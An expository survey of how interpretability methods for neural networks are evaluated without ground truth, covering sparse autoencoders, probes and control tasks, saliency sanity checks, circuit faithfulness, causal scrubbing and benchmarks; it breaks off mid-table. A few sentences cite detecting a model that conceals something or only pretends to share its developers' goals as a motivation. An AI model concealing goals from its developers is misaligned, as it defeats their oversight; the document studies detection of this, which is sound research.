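# Evaluating interpretability methods without ground truth about model internals

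## What interpretability methods claim and why it is hard to check

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. Researchers examine a network's internals as well as its output. They use some methods to search the network's internal numbers for a concept, such as "French text" or "harmful request", and others to try to trace the computation that led from a prompt to a reply. Each method produces a claim about the network, and people would like to rely on these claims, for instance to find out whether a model that behaves well in tests is concealing something.

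Such a claim is hard to check because nobody can look inside a language model and see which concepts are there. Image classifiers are easier to test. People can see whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog, so they label a few thousand photographs and count how often the classifier agrees with them. Interpretability researchers have no such set of correct answers, usually called *ground truth*, to test their methods against.

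### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's *activation*. In GPT-2 Small, an old model that is still popular because it takes little compute to study, the list is 768 numbers long. Anyone with a copy of the model can read all 768 exactly, but it is hard to say what they mean because a single number often goes up for several unrelated things.

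Most methods therefore look at directions instead of single numbers. A *feature* is a property that the model represents, and the usual assumption is that each feature has a direction of its own in the space of activations, so that an activation x is roughly a sum:

x ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + a₃f₃ + …

Each f is a feature's direction, and each a is that feature's strength on the token, which is usually zero for most features. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Some concepts seem to lie along curves or to need several dimensions.

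If the directions had to be at right angles to one another, 768 numbers could represent only 768 features. *Superposition* is the hypothesis that models represent many more features than that, along directions that overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) showed this in very small networks trained on made-up data. A network would represent five features in two dimensions once the features were rare enough.

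*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, another survey, by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives the smallest example. Two features, each either present (1) or absent (0), are stored in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. If h is positive, the first feature is present; if it is negative, the second is. The scheme fails only when both are present, because they cancel and h is zero, as it is when neither is present. If each feature is present independently in 1 percent of inputs, both are present in one input in 10,000. At that rate, a decoder that treats positive and negative values separately captures about 99 percent of the variation in each feature, while the best linear readout captures half, however rare the features are.

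It is still a hypothesis that large language models do this on a large scale. Barez and colleagues point out that single neurons can respond to several unrelated things even in networks with enough capacity to represent them separately.

### Probes, steering and ablation

A *linear probe* is the simplest way to look for a property. A researcher collects texts with and without the property, records the model's activations on them, and fits a linear classifier to separate the two groups. A good score shows that the activations contain the information, though the model may never use it. The information may also be present when the score is bad, as the example of two features in one number shows. The labels in this procedure describe only the texts, so the network's internal workings remain unlabeled.

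*Steering* changes the activation while the model runs, usually by adding a multiple of a direction v, so that x becomes x + αv. A common choice for v is the difference between the average activations on two sets of prompts, such as prompts the model refuses and prompts it answers. Adding or subtracting that direction can strongly change how often the model refuses. *Ablation* removes part of the computation, or replaces it with an average or with a value from another input, and measures how the output changes. If the output gets much worse, the model needed that part. If the output stays the same, the result is harder to interpret, since another part may perform the same function.

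Interpretability methods support claims of quite different strength. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels. The weakest claim is that some decoder can guess the feature better with the activation than without it. The second is that a stated kind of decoder can read the feature accurately, and the third is that the method recovers the feature's actual direction. The fourth is that replacing the activation with a reconstruction leaves the model's behavior intact, and the fifth is that intervening on the feature changes that behavior. The strongest is that the explanation correctly predicts cases that weren't used to build it. A method can succeed on one level and fail on another. For example, a researcher can read a feature's value accurately and still have its direction wrong.

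### The sparse autoencoder

A probe finds only what somebody thought to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is an attempt to get a list of features with no labels at all. It is a small second network, which researchers train on a very large number of activations from one layer of the model. Its first half, the encoder, turns an activation x into a list z that is usually much longer:

z = σ(Wx + b)

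Here W is a learned matrix, b is a learned list of offsets, and σ is a function that sets negative values to zero (some versions keep only the k largest values). Each entry of z is a *latent*. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from the latents:

x̂ = Dz + c

Every column of D is a direction, so apart from the constant c the reconstruction x̂ is a weighted sum of directions, just like the sum of features above. The hope is that if activations really do have that form, the columns of D will settle on the model's features. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to make this quantity small:

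loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + |z₃| + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most latents to zero, and λ sets its weight. A more direct penalty would count the active latents (the average count is called L0), but small adjustments of the weights don't change that count, so it provides no gradient for training. Researchers usually fix the columns of D at length one. Otherwise training could shrink the latents and lengthen the columns to compensate, which would reduce the penalty without making the latents sparser.

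Take the token "Einstein" in a sentence about physics, for which GPT-2 Small computes 768 numbers at layer 8. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) uses eight SAEs for this layer, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. In the largest, the encoder turns the 768 numbers into 98,304, nearly all of them zero. Suppose, for simplicity, that only three latents are nonzero, with values 5, 2 and 1. The decoder adds five times the first latent's direction, twice the second's, once the third's, and c, which approximates the original 768 numbers. The penalty for this token is 8λ. A latent has no name until a researcher, or nowadays another language model, reads other passages on which it is active and writes a label such as "Einstein" or "surnames".

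The label may not correspond to a single unit in GPT-2's computation. Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first, and a latent for "Einstein" split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. It is unclear whether the original latent or the smaller ones should count as features.

An SAE's loss can't show whether its latents match the model's features, and it is sometimes lower when they don't. Leask and colleagues imagine a model that represents three colors and three shapes, six features in all. Suppose the directions for "blue" and "square" are at right angles. Reconstructing a blue square exactly from a "blue" latent and a "square" latent, each with value 1, adds a sparsity penalty of 2λ to the loss. A single "blue square" latent, pointing halfway between the two, gives the same reconstruction with a value of √2, so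 the penalty is only about 1.4λ. An SAE with nine latents will therefore have a lower loss if it learns the nine combinations than if it learns the six features.

### Three things "ground truth" could mean

In interpretability, people use "ground truth" to mean at least three things: the features a model represents, the mechanism that computes an output, and the cause of a behavior. Researchers can find out much more about some of these than about others.

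Nobody has the true list of features for a real language model, and there is no known way to get it. A researcher can test a single feature, for example by training a probe for sentiment and then steering along the direction it finds, but this only tests a property someone has already thought of and leaves the rest of the list unchecked. Some mathematical results guarantee that an SAE-like method will recover the true directions, but the classical ones require that those directions barely overlap. Barez and colleagues think heavy overlap is likely unavoidable in large language models. They also report that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their features. It is therefore unlikely that all of these SAEs have found the true features.

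A model may have no single correct set of features. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, wrote in a 2025 research update that it was unclear to them whether "true concepts" exist inside models, and Leask and colleagues are also uncertain. If "Einstein" is a good unit for one purpose and "scientist" plus "Germany" for another, then it makes no sense to grade an SAE against a single correct set. How much this matters depends on the use. Smith and colleagues argue that a decent approximation may be enough to debug a strange failure, or to notice that a model is only pretending to share its developers' goals. Showing that a model contains no deceptive feature, however, would take a complete list of its features.

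Researchers can inspect every weight and multiplication in a network, but they lack a correct description of the mechanism that is short enough for a person to follow. They usually propose a *circuit*, the subset of the network responsible for a behavior, and test it by intervention. They ablate everything outside the circuit and check whether the output stays the same, or they swap internal values between runs on two inputs and check whether the output changes as the description predicts.

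This is real evidence, but competing descriptions can pass all the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied a network small enough that they could enumerate the candidate explanations. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and was trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Many different circuits reproduced its behavior without error, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. They also tried two candidate algorithms on the swapping test, and both passed perfectly at several different places in the network. XOR has only four possible inputs, so a test has few chances to tell explanations apart. Competing explanations may well be scarcer in a language model that handles varied text, but nobody can enumerate them to check.

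One fallback is to treat a published analysis by human experts as the answer key. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, did this for an AI agent that explains circuits, using six tasks from the literature. The agent appeared competitive with the experts, but they concluded that replicating experts has key limitations as a test. One problem is that expert accounts change, so a tool can earn full marks for reproducing an account that later proves incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe such a case, involving small networks trained on group operations, a generalized kind of arithmetic. One team published an account of the learned algorithm in 2023, another argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and proposed a different one, and a third showed in 2025 that both were incomplete.

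The cause of a particular behavior is easier to find, because part of it often lies in the prompt, and anyone who can run the model can change the prompt. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Google's Gemma-3-27B. The prompt asked the model to explain a script containing a function randomNum(max, min), which picks a random whole number from zero up to one less than its first argument and adds the second. In 26 of 30 responses, the model said that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when it returns values from 2 to 11. With the parameters renamed from max and min to a and b and the arithmetic unchanged, the model made this mistake in 1 of 30 responses. So the names were at least a large part of the cause.

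That result is about as clear as such results get, but it is still a partial answer. The edit shows that the names matter, but not what the model does with them internally or where in training it learned to use them. Other edits might matter too. Karvonen and colleagues treat the measured effect of each edit as ground truth, but not the written explanations based on those effects, many of which they expect to be partly wrong. Asking the model why it gave its answer doesn't help much either. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes, many plausible stories will fit any behavior after the fact, and language models can confidently give reasons that had nothing to do with how they reached an answer.

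### What researchers use instead

Without ground truth about a model's internals, researchers evaluate interpretability methods with substitutes. The easiest to use are *proxy metrics*, scores such as reconstruction error that can be computed for any SAE and are supposed to track the quality of an explanation. Researchers also build *known-answer test beds* by generating synthetic data from known features or deliberately training a behavior into a model, then check whether a method finds those features or that behavior. Success on these test beds may not carry over to models that were not built for testing.

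*Downstream tasks* measure whether a method is useful rather than whether its claims are true. Smith and colleagues define such a task as one that can be described without mentioning interpretability, such as flagging harmful requests, so simpler methods can be compared on it too. *Random controls* check the scores themselves. For example, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) freezes parts of an SAE at random values and compares its score with that of a normally trained one, to see how much of the score depends on what the SAE learned. *Uplift* is the success rate of a human or AI investigator with the tool minus the success rate without it. Measuring uplift requires knowing what counts as success, so these studies rely on planted behaviors or on the measured effects of prompt edits.

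## From 2017: first tests of saliency maps, probes and circuits

Researchers were arguing about several of these substitutes for ground truth before sparse autoencoders became popular. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) observed that people mostly judged explanations on the principle that "you'll know it when you see it", and they proposed three levels of evaluation. The most demanding level tests explanations in a real application. If an explanation is meant to help doctors diagnose a disease, doctors should try to diagnose the disease with it, and an important baseline is how well they do with explanations written by other people. A less demanding level gives lay people a simplified task. They might see an input and an explanation, then predict the model's output or say what change to the input would change that output. The least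 demanding level uses only a formal proxy, such as sparsity, without any people.

Doshi-Velez and Kim thought proxies were most appropriate once experiments with people had validated them. Sparser explanations are better only if people understand them better, which a sparsity score can't show. The reconstruction error and L0 of a sparse autoencoder both belong to this proxy level of evaluation, which requires the fewest resources.

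### Saliency maps and randomized networks

A *saliency map* shows which parts of an input mattered to a classifier. If a network labels a photograph as a junco, a small bird, the map might highlight the head and wings. The simplest method uses the gradient, which measures for each pixel how much the score for "junco" would change if the pixel's value changed slightly. *Guided backpropagation* does the same but drops negative values as it passes the gradient back through the network. *GradCAM* uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer. *Integrated gradients* adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies the total by the difference between the two images.

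Nobody has the correct saliency map for a real network, and researchers had often judged maps by how convincing they looked. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested a weaker requirement than correctness, that a map that explains a network should change when the network does. In their weight test, they replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back toward the input, and compared the maps before and after. In their label test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorized more than 95 percent of them. They compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

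The plain gradient and GradCAM passed, since their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided GradCAM, which combines it with GradCAM. Their maps stayed almost the same in the weight test no matter how much of the network was random. Such methods are useless for debugging because they would produce nearly the same picture for a working network and a broken one. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, an image filter that uses no trained model, and its output looked very similar to some of the saliency maps.

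Integrated gradients gave a mixed result, as did a simpler method that multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. The bird was still visible in the maps after several blocks of the network had been randomized, but the signs of the values, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the label, were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The bird stayed visible because of the multiplication by pixel values. In a picture of a handwritten digit, for example, the background pixels are zero, so the map is zero there whatever the weights are, and the digit remains visible.

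*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that the outcome of the randomization test depends on the images. It used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, so a good map had a specific object to highlight. On these pictures, guided backpropagation passed the test, as the plain gradient did. Its earlier failure may therefore have come partly from photographs with one main object, where a good map and an edge detector highlight much the same pixels.

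The weight test is still in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applied it to a new image classifier and found that the maps changed a lot. A map that passes the test depends on the weights, but it can still highlight the wrong pixels.

### Control tasks for probes

A probe is a classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations, and it may learn to compute that property on its own. Given enough training data, a sufficiently flexible probe can learn almost any labeling from activations that preserve the input. A high score might then be weak evidence of how the model represents the property.

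In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much probes could rely on memorizing words. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model, using 45 tags such as "singular noun". For the *control task*, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags, so "cat" might be tagged as an adverb in every sentence. A probe can do well on this task only by identifying each word and memorizing its tag. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

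| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes have nearly the same accuracy on the real task. The large nonlinear probe also predicts random tags nearly as well, so its 97.3 percent accuracy on the real task is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech in an accessible way. Shrinking the probe's hidden layer barely reduced that accuracy and made the probe much more selective.

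Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe's accuracy was 97.2 percent on ELMo's first layer, 96.6 on its second, and 96.3 on an untrained network on top of ELMo's word embeddings. However, the second layer had the highest selectivity, at 31.4, compared with 26.0 for the first layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggested that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that probes there use it as a shortcut.

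The method assumes that activations can't contain the answers to a random task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questioned this after its own probe, which works by prompting a language model, reached 74.48 percent on a control task. That probe had the lowest selectivity of those tested, though other experiments in the same paper supported the opposite conclusion. If word identity is easy to read from the activations, high control accuracy comes partly from the activations, and subtracting it penalizes the probe for a property of the activations.

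Control tasks are still used despite this objection, and Barez and colleagues present them as a baseline for probes. Recent versions test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in an internal state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.263 with Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.284 with Llama 3.1 8B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

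### A neuron with several meanings

Another common method, which needs no labels, is to collect the sentences that most activate a neuron and look for what they have in common. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues tried this on Google's language model BERT in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). Among questions from Quora, neuron 221 in the last layer responded most to those about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia sentences, the ones that activated it most began with dates and described events such as the Battle of Britain. In a collection of novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

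Each of these patterns would have been a plausible label if the researchers had used only one dataset. Across four datasets, they found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. Annotators also looked at groups of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or randomly drawn. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of 25 groups for neurons (80 percent), 27 of 33 groups for random directions in activation space (82 percent), and 4 of 29 groups of randomly drawn sentences (14 percent). The test therefore did not distinguish neurons from random directions.

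Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so the ten furthest along any direction will often resemble one another. Different datasets occupy different regions, so what those ten sentences have in common changes with the dataset. The team also found some directions whose meaning was more consistent across datasets, and they advised researchers to check every interpretation on several datasets. The same risk applies when an SAE latent is labeled from the passages that activate it most. Researchers have since also compared SAEs with random controls.

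### Circuits and faithfulness

A label for one neuron leaves out how the network uses it. A circuit is a more ambitious explanation, since it names the components and connections that supposedly produce a behavior. The usual measure of success is *faithfulness*, the share of the network's performance that the circuit retains when everything outside it is ablated. One common definition is

faithfulness = (circuit − empty) / (full model − empty)

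where "empty" is the score with every component ablated. If the circuit scores 3.5, the empty circuit 0.5 and the full model 4.0, faithfulness is 3.0 / 3.5, or 86 percent. Subtracting the empty score matters when it is high. If the empty circuit scored 3.0, the same circuit would have recovered only half of the available improvement.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found the best-known circuit in GPT-2 Small and described it in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The task is to complete prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name, in this case "Mary". This task is still a popular test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it because the answer is a single token, the model gets some prompts wrong, and researchers can vary the names, places and wording separately.

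The proposed circuit has 26 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others use this to steer attention away from "John", and a third group copies the remaining name to the output. To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the activation of each head outside it with that head's average activation on similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This removes information about which name is the answer but keeps what the sentences have in common, such as that a name should come next.

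They measured performance by the *logit difference*, which is how much higher the model scores "Mary" than "John" before converting scores to probabilities. The average difference was 3.56 for the full model and 3.10 for the circuit. They reported that the circuit achieved 87 percent of the model's performance, without subtracting the score of an empty circuit.

An explanation can be faithful and still leave out part of a mechanism. If a network contains two identical circuits and either is enough to produce the answer, an explanation that mentions only one is perfectly faithful but incomplete. GPT-2 has similar redundancy. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the heads that copy the name, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent, because other heads took over.

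They therefore added a *completeness* test. Remove the same set of heads K from the circuit and from the full model, and the two should still perform alike:

incompleteness = |F(circuit without K) − F(model without K)|

Here F is the average logit difference. The gap should be small for every K, but there are too many sets to try them all. The gaps were small for random sets and for whole groups of similar heads. A search that added heads to K one at a time to maximize the gap found sets with a gap of 3.09, which is 87 percent of the model's original score. The circuit did better on *minimality*, which requires that every head be needed. For each head, there was a situation in which removing it changed performance by at least 1 percent of the original score.

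Wang and colleagues also built a simpler circuit without the backup heads and some others. Its score differed from the full model's by only 0.1, so it was more faithful than their main circuit. Removing random sets of heads or whole groups showed that it was less complete, but both circuits did about equally badly when a targeted search chose which heads to remove.

Wang and colleagues also used their explanation to predict the model's errors. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating the correct name as well should make it choose the wrong one more often. As predicted, adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of prompts on which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7 to 23 percent. Repeating the wrong name again instead gave 0.4 percent. Wang and colleagues conceded, however, that someone could have found such examples without the circuit.

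### Causal scrubbing

A circuit is mostly a claim about where a computation happens. In *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), the AI safety research group Redwood Research tried to test claims about what each part computes as well. A precise hypothesis implies which activations are interchangeable, so researchers can swap all of those at once and see whether the model still works.

Take a small model whose input is three numbers. According to the hypothesis, part A checks whether the first number is above 3, part B checks the second, and part D combines them to determine whether at least one is. The third number and a further part, C, don't matter. One round of the test goes like this:

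1. Pick a reference input, say (5, 6, 7). At least one of the first two numbers is above 3, so the answer at D is "yes".
2. Pick a random input that also gives "yes" at D, say (8, 0, 4). Under the hypothesis, D's activation on this input should serve just as well.
3. Rebuild that activation from its parts. For A, use an input whose first number is also above 3, like the 8. For B, use a different input whose second number is not above 3, like the 0. Fill in the numbers that A and B supposedly ignore from random inputs.
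4. For C, use its activation on any random input.
5. Run D on this patchwork and compare the model's output with the correct answer for (5, 6, 7).

The average loss over many rounds of replacement should match the model's normal loss if the hypothesis is right. Redwood used activations from other real inputs as replacements, rather than zeros or averages, because the claim being tested is that a part carries no relevant information, and these activations are values the network normally sees.

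Redwood first tested explanations of a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. On a scale where the normal loss is 100 percent and the loss with shuffled labels is 0, two partial versions of the explanation scored 88 and 84 percent, and the full version scored 72. A more precise explanation allows more swaps, so it has more chances to fail. Redwood also tested explanations of *induction*, in which a two-layer language model continues a repeated sequence (after "A B … A", it predicts "B"). The standard explanation recovered only 35 percent of performance. Revisions that let the relevant heads use more information raised this to 86 percent.

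A high score doesn't prove an explanation correct. If two properties always occur together in the data, the swaps can't distinguish a detector of one from a detector of the other. An explanation can also score too high if it leaves out parts of the network that suppress the behavior.

The percentages were hard to interpret. A few months later one coauthor admitted to being "pretty confused" about them, and proposed judging explanations by downstream goals, such as whether they help to construct inputs that fool the model. Buck Shlegeris, a coauthor, later wrote that the poor scores helped persuade the group to give up interpretability research. He thinks faithful explanations of realistic models are probably infeasible. But one commenter worried that the method set the bar too high, and another found that published explanations of models doing modular arithmetic held up quite well under it.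 Related work has continued under the name *causal abstraction*, and Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues developed a general theory of it in *Causal Abstraction* (2025).

### Scores that depend on the ablation

Even the plain faithfulness score depends on how the ablation is done. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same ablation procedure. They retested the circuit of Wang and colleagues with several reasonable variations. Ablating individual connections instead of whole heads raised the score. Ablating heads at every token position lowered it, as did using activations from other prompts instead of averages. The score, originally 87 percent, could rise above 100 percent or fall below zero.

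The score also depends on whether one averages over prompts before or after computing the percentage. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both pairs average 2.5, so averaging first gives 100 percent. Computing each percentage first gives 75 and 200, which average to 137.5. Miller and colleagues found a substantial difference of this kind in the real data. Scores on single prompts varied widely, with outliers in the tens of thousands of percent, so a good average can include many prompts on which the circuit and the model behave differently.

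Whether a connection belongs to a model's "true" circuit can depend on how researchers ablate it, even when they know the model's algorithm exactly. Miller and colleagues showed this with tiny transformers that a program called Tracr compiles from written code. One of them computes what share of the characters so far are the letter x. A connection in it carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Setting the connection to zero destroys that information and breaks the model, but replacing it with its value from another input changes nothing.

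Earlier work had used one kind of ablation to define the correct circuit and another to run the search algorithms, which then appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind for both, and made all the algorithms work on connections, all three recovered the circuit perfectly. This seems to me the most useful result in the paper, because it turns a complaint about unstable scores into a requirement that anyone reporting a faithfulness score specify which information the circuit has to supply and which it is given.

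### Several circuits for one behavior

Even when the ablation method is held fixed, more than one explanation can fit. In the small XOR network described earlier, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that reproduced the behavior perfectly, and each had an average of 536 valid interpretations in terms of logic gates. Their two candidate algorithms matched the network perfectly in a total of 159 ways.

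The problem was worse in larger networks, where the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. This gives some hope for language models, which have to learn many tasks. But when Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

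Having many valid explanations may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a network, because any explanation that reliably lets them do that is enough.

Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, so researchers have tested whether a search finds the same circuit when it is repeated. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that a popular family of search methods, based on edge attribution patching, often finds different ones. These methods estimate each connection's importance, average the estimates over a set of prompts, and keep the highest-scoring connections. The estimates vary from prompt to prompt, and a small change in the average can push a connection above or below the cutoff. However, the stability measure counted all connections equally, so an important core might have stayed the same while minor connections changed.

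*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) introduces CEAP, a partial remedy for this instability. CEAP's circuits were at least as stable as those of the earlier method, and usually more stable, at similar faithfulness. The paper also found that different sentence templates activate different circuits for what researchers had treated as one task, so some of the apparent instability may come from mixing several mechanisms.

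### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

With so many choices of task, ablation and score, it was hard to tell whether new methods improved on old ones. *MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) compares methods on four tasks and five models under common rules. One track tests how well methods find the circuit for a task. It scores each method by the area under its faithfulness curve across a range of circuit sizes, so researchers can't raise a method's score by picking a favorable size. The best methods either estimated the effect of ablating each component or learned which components to mask.

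The other track concerns *causal variables*, the intermediate quantities in a proposed account of a computation, such as which name occurs twice. A method has to locate the variable in the activations, and the test is whether changing it there changes the model's output as the account predicts. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses supervision to learn where a given variable lies, did best. SAE latents did no better than the model's ordinary neurons. It is unsurprising that SAEs did worse than DAS, since they learn their directions without information about the target variable. Their failure to beat neurons is a more serious weakness, because using neurons requires no extra training.

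The benchmark soon became the basis of a competition, described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025). Combining several circuit-finding methods helped, as did filtering out components with unstable effects. Nonlinear methods substantially improved results for causal variables. Those gains warrant the same caution as Hewitt and Liang's nonlinear probes, since a more flexible method has more ways to fit a variable that the model doesn't use.

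Méloux and colleagues describe an earlier dispute of this sort about DAS. In 2023, critics argued that its interventions can activate normally dormant pathways and so misrepresent how the model works. Defenders replied in 2024 that the resulting explanations still allow researchers to predict and manipulate the model's behavior.

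## 2023–2024: reconstruction, sparsity and readable labels as scores

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) spread quickly in 2023 and 2024. During that time, papers usually compared SAEs on proxy metrics: how few latents they used, how well they reconstructed activations, and how easily a person or a language model could label the latents.

### L0, explained variance and loss recovered

L0 measures sparsity:

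L0 = average over many tokens of (number of nonzero latents)

Explained variance measures reconstruction. If x̄ is the average activation in the dataset, then

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

An SAE's fraction of variance explained is 1 if it reconstructs every activation exactly and 0 if it always outputs the average activation. Some papers instead report one minus this score, called "fraction of variance unexplained" or "normalized error".

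Explained variance treats all errors alike, but a small error in a direction that later layers rely on can do more damage than a large error elsewhere. Researchers therefore also splice the SAE into the language model. They run the model on ordinary text, replace the activation at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, and let the later layers continue from there. Then they measure the model's loss, which is higher the worse it predicts the next token. *Loss recovered* puts the damage on a scale:

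loss recovered = 1 − (loss with SAE − clean loss) / (loss with zeros − clean loss)

The "loss with zeros" is the model's loss when researchers replace the activation with zeros. Suppose the clean loss is 3.0, the loss with the SAE is 3.3, and the loss with zeros is 12.0. The SAE recovers 1 − 0.3/9.0, or about 97 percent, of the loss.

The 97 percent score is high mostly because a loss of 12.0 is so poor. Later layers never receive all zeros in normal use, and a model that does receive them can barely predict text. A much weaker language model with a loss of 3.3 would also score 97 percent on this scale.

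The score also depends heavily on where the SAE sits. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, lists losses for Google's Gemma-7B. Zeroing the whole activation at layer 13 raises the loss from 2.54 to 30.36, while zeroing only the attention heads' contribution at that layer raises it by 0.014. An SAE that added 0.007 to the loss would therefore recover 99.97 percent in the first case and 50 percent in the second.

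Rajamanoharan and colleagues think the average activation is a better baseline than zeros, and that the plain increase in loss may be more informative than either. They point out that the choice of baseline can't change how two SAEs at the same place in a model rank, because it rescales both scores in the same way. The zero baseline is misleading mainly when someone quotes the percentage as evidence that an SAE has captured nearly everything a layer does.

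*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) measured the loss in terms of training compute. An SAE with 16 million latents, trained on OpenAI's GPT-4, scored 98.2 percent on loss recovered against the zero baseline. But with the SAE spliced in, GPT-4's loss only matched that of a language model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's compute. This measure is much easier to interpret than loss recovered, but it's harder to use because it requires knowing how loss falls with compute in the same family of models.

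### Curves of reconstruction against sparsity

An SAE can usually reconstruct better by activating more latents, so neither L0 nor reconstruction means much alone. Researchers train several SAEs of one design with different sparsity settings and plot reconstruction against L0 as a curve. One design beats another if it reconstructs better at every L0.

A lot of work in 2024 went into improving this curve. The standard SAE has a known flaw, *shrinkage*, which comes from penalizing the size of the latents as well as their number. If an activation is 5 times one latent's direction and that latent has value z, the loss is (5 − z)² + λz. The loss is lowest at z = 5 − λ/2, so with λ = 1 the SAE learns to output 4.5 instead of the correct value, 5.

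Three new designs avoided this. *Gated* SAEs use one calculation to decide which latents are active and another to set their strength, and the penalty applies only to the decision. *TopK* SAEs, which Gao and colleagues used for GPT-4, keep the k largest latents and set the rest to zero, so L0 is k and training needs no sparsity penalty. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) proposed *JumpReLU* SAEs, which learn a threshold for each latent and set anything below it to zero. Their penalty is the number of active latents. That count gives no gradient on a single token, but its average over many tokens changes smoothly as a threshold moves, and the team estimated the slope from values close to the threshold.

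New SAE designs considerably improved the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity. At many places in the models tested, Gated SAEs needed half as many active latents as standard SAEs for the same loss recovered, even though the standard SAEs had dictionaries 50 percent larger to offset their lower training compute. Gao and colleagues found TopK clearly better than the standard design and about as good as Gated on reconstruction error. On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs with about 131,000 latents reconstructed better than Gated ones, and as well as or slightly better than TopK.

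Readability hardly changed. For the Gated paper, raters scored 342 latents as 0 (uninterpretable), 1 (maybe) or 2 (interpretable), mostly without knowing which kind of SAE each came from. Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. For the JumpReLU paper, five raters judged 405 latents from the three new designs and found them about equally interpretable.

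Both teams reasonably presented these ratings as a check that better reconstruction hadn't made the latents harder to read. But the ratings also show that halving L0 produced no clear gain in what people could understand. Rajamanoharan and colleagues wrote in the JumpReLU paper that the science of evaluating SAEs was "still in its infancy", and that it was unclear how well even the interpretability ratings tracked usefulness.

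### Feature absorption and feature splitting

A better reconstruction-sparsity curve can also come with worse latents. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case in a footnote, where an SAE with unlimited latents assigns a separate one to every possible activation. It would reconstruct perfectly with an L0 of 1, but it would be a lookup table that reveals no structure.

The problem arises in small dictionaries too. Suppose a model represents a cat as direction a, meaning "animal", and a dog as a + d, where d stands for whatever is particular to dogs. Cats and dogs are equally common. Here are two dictionaries an SAE could learn:

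| Dictionary | Active on a cat | Active on a dog | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
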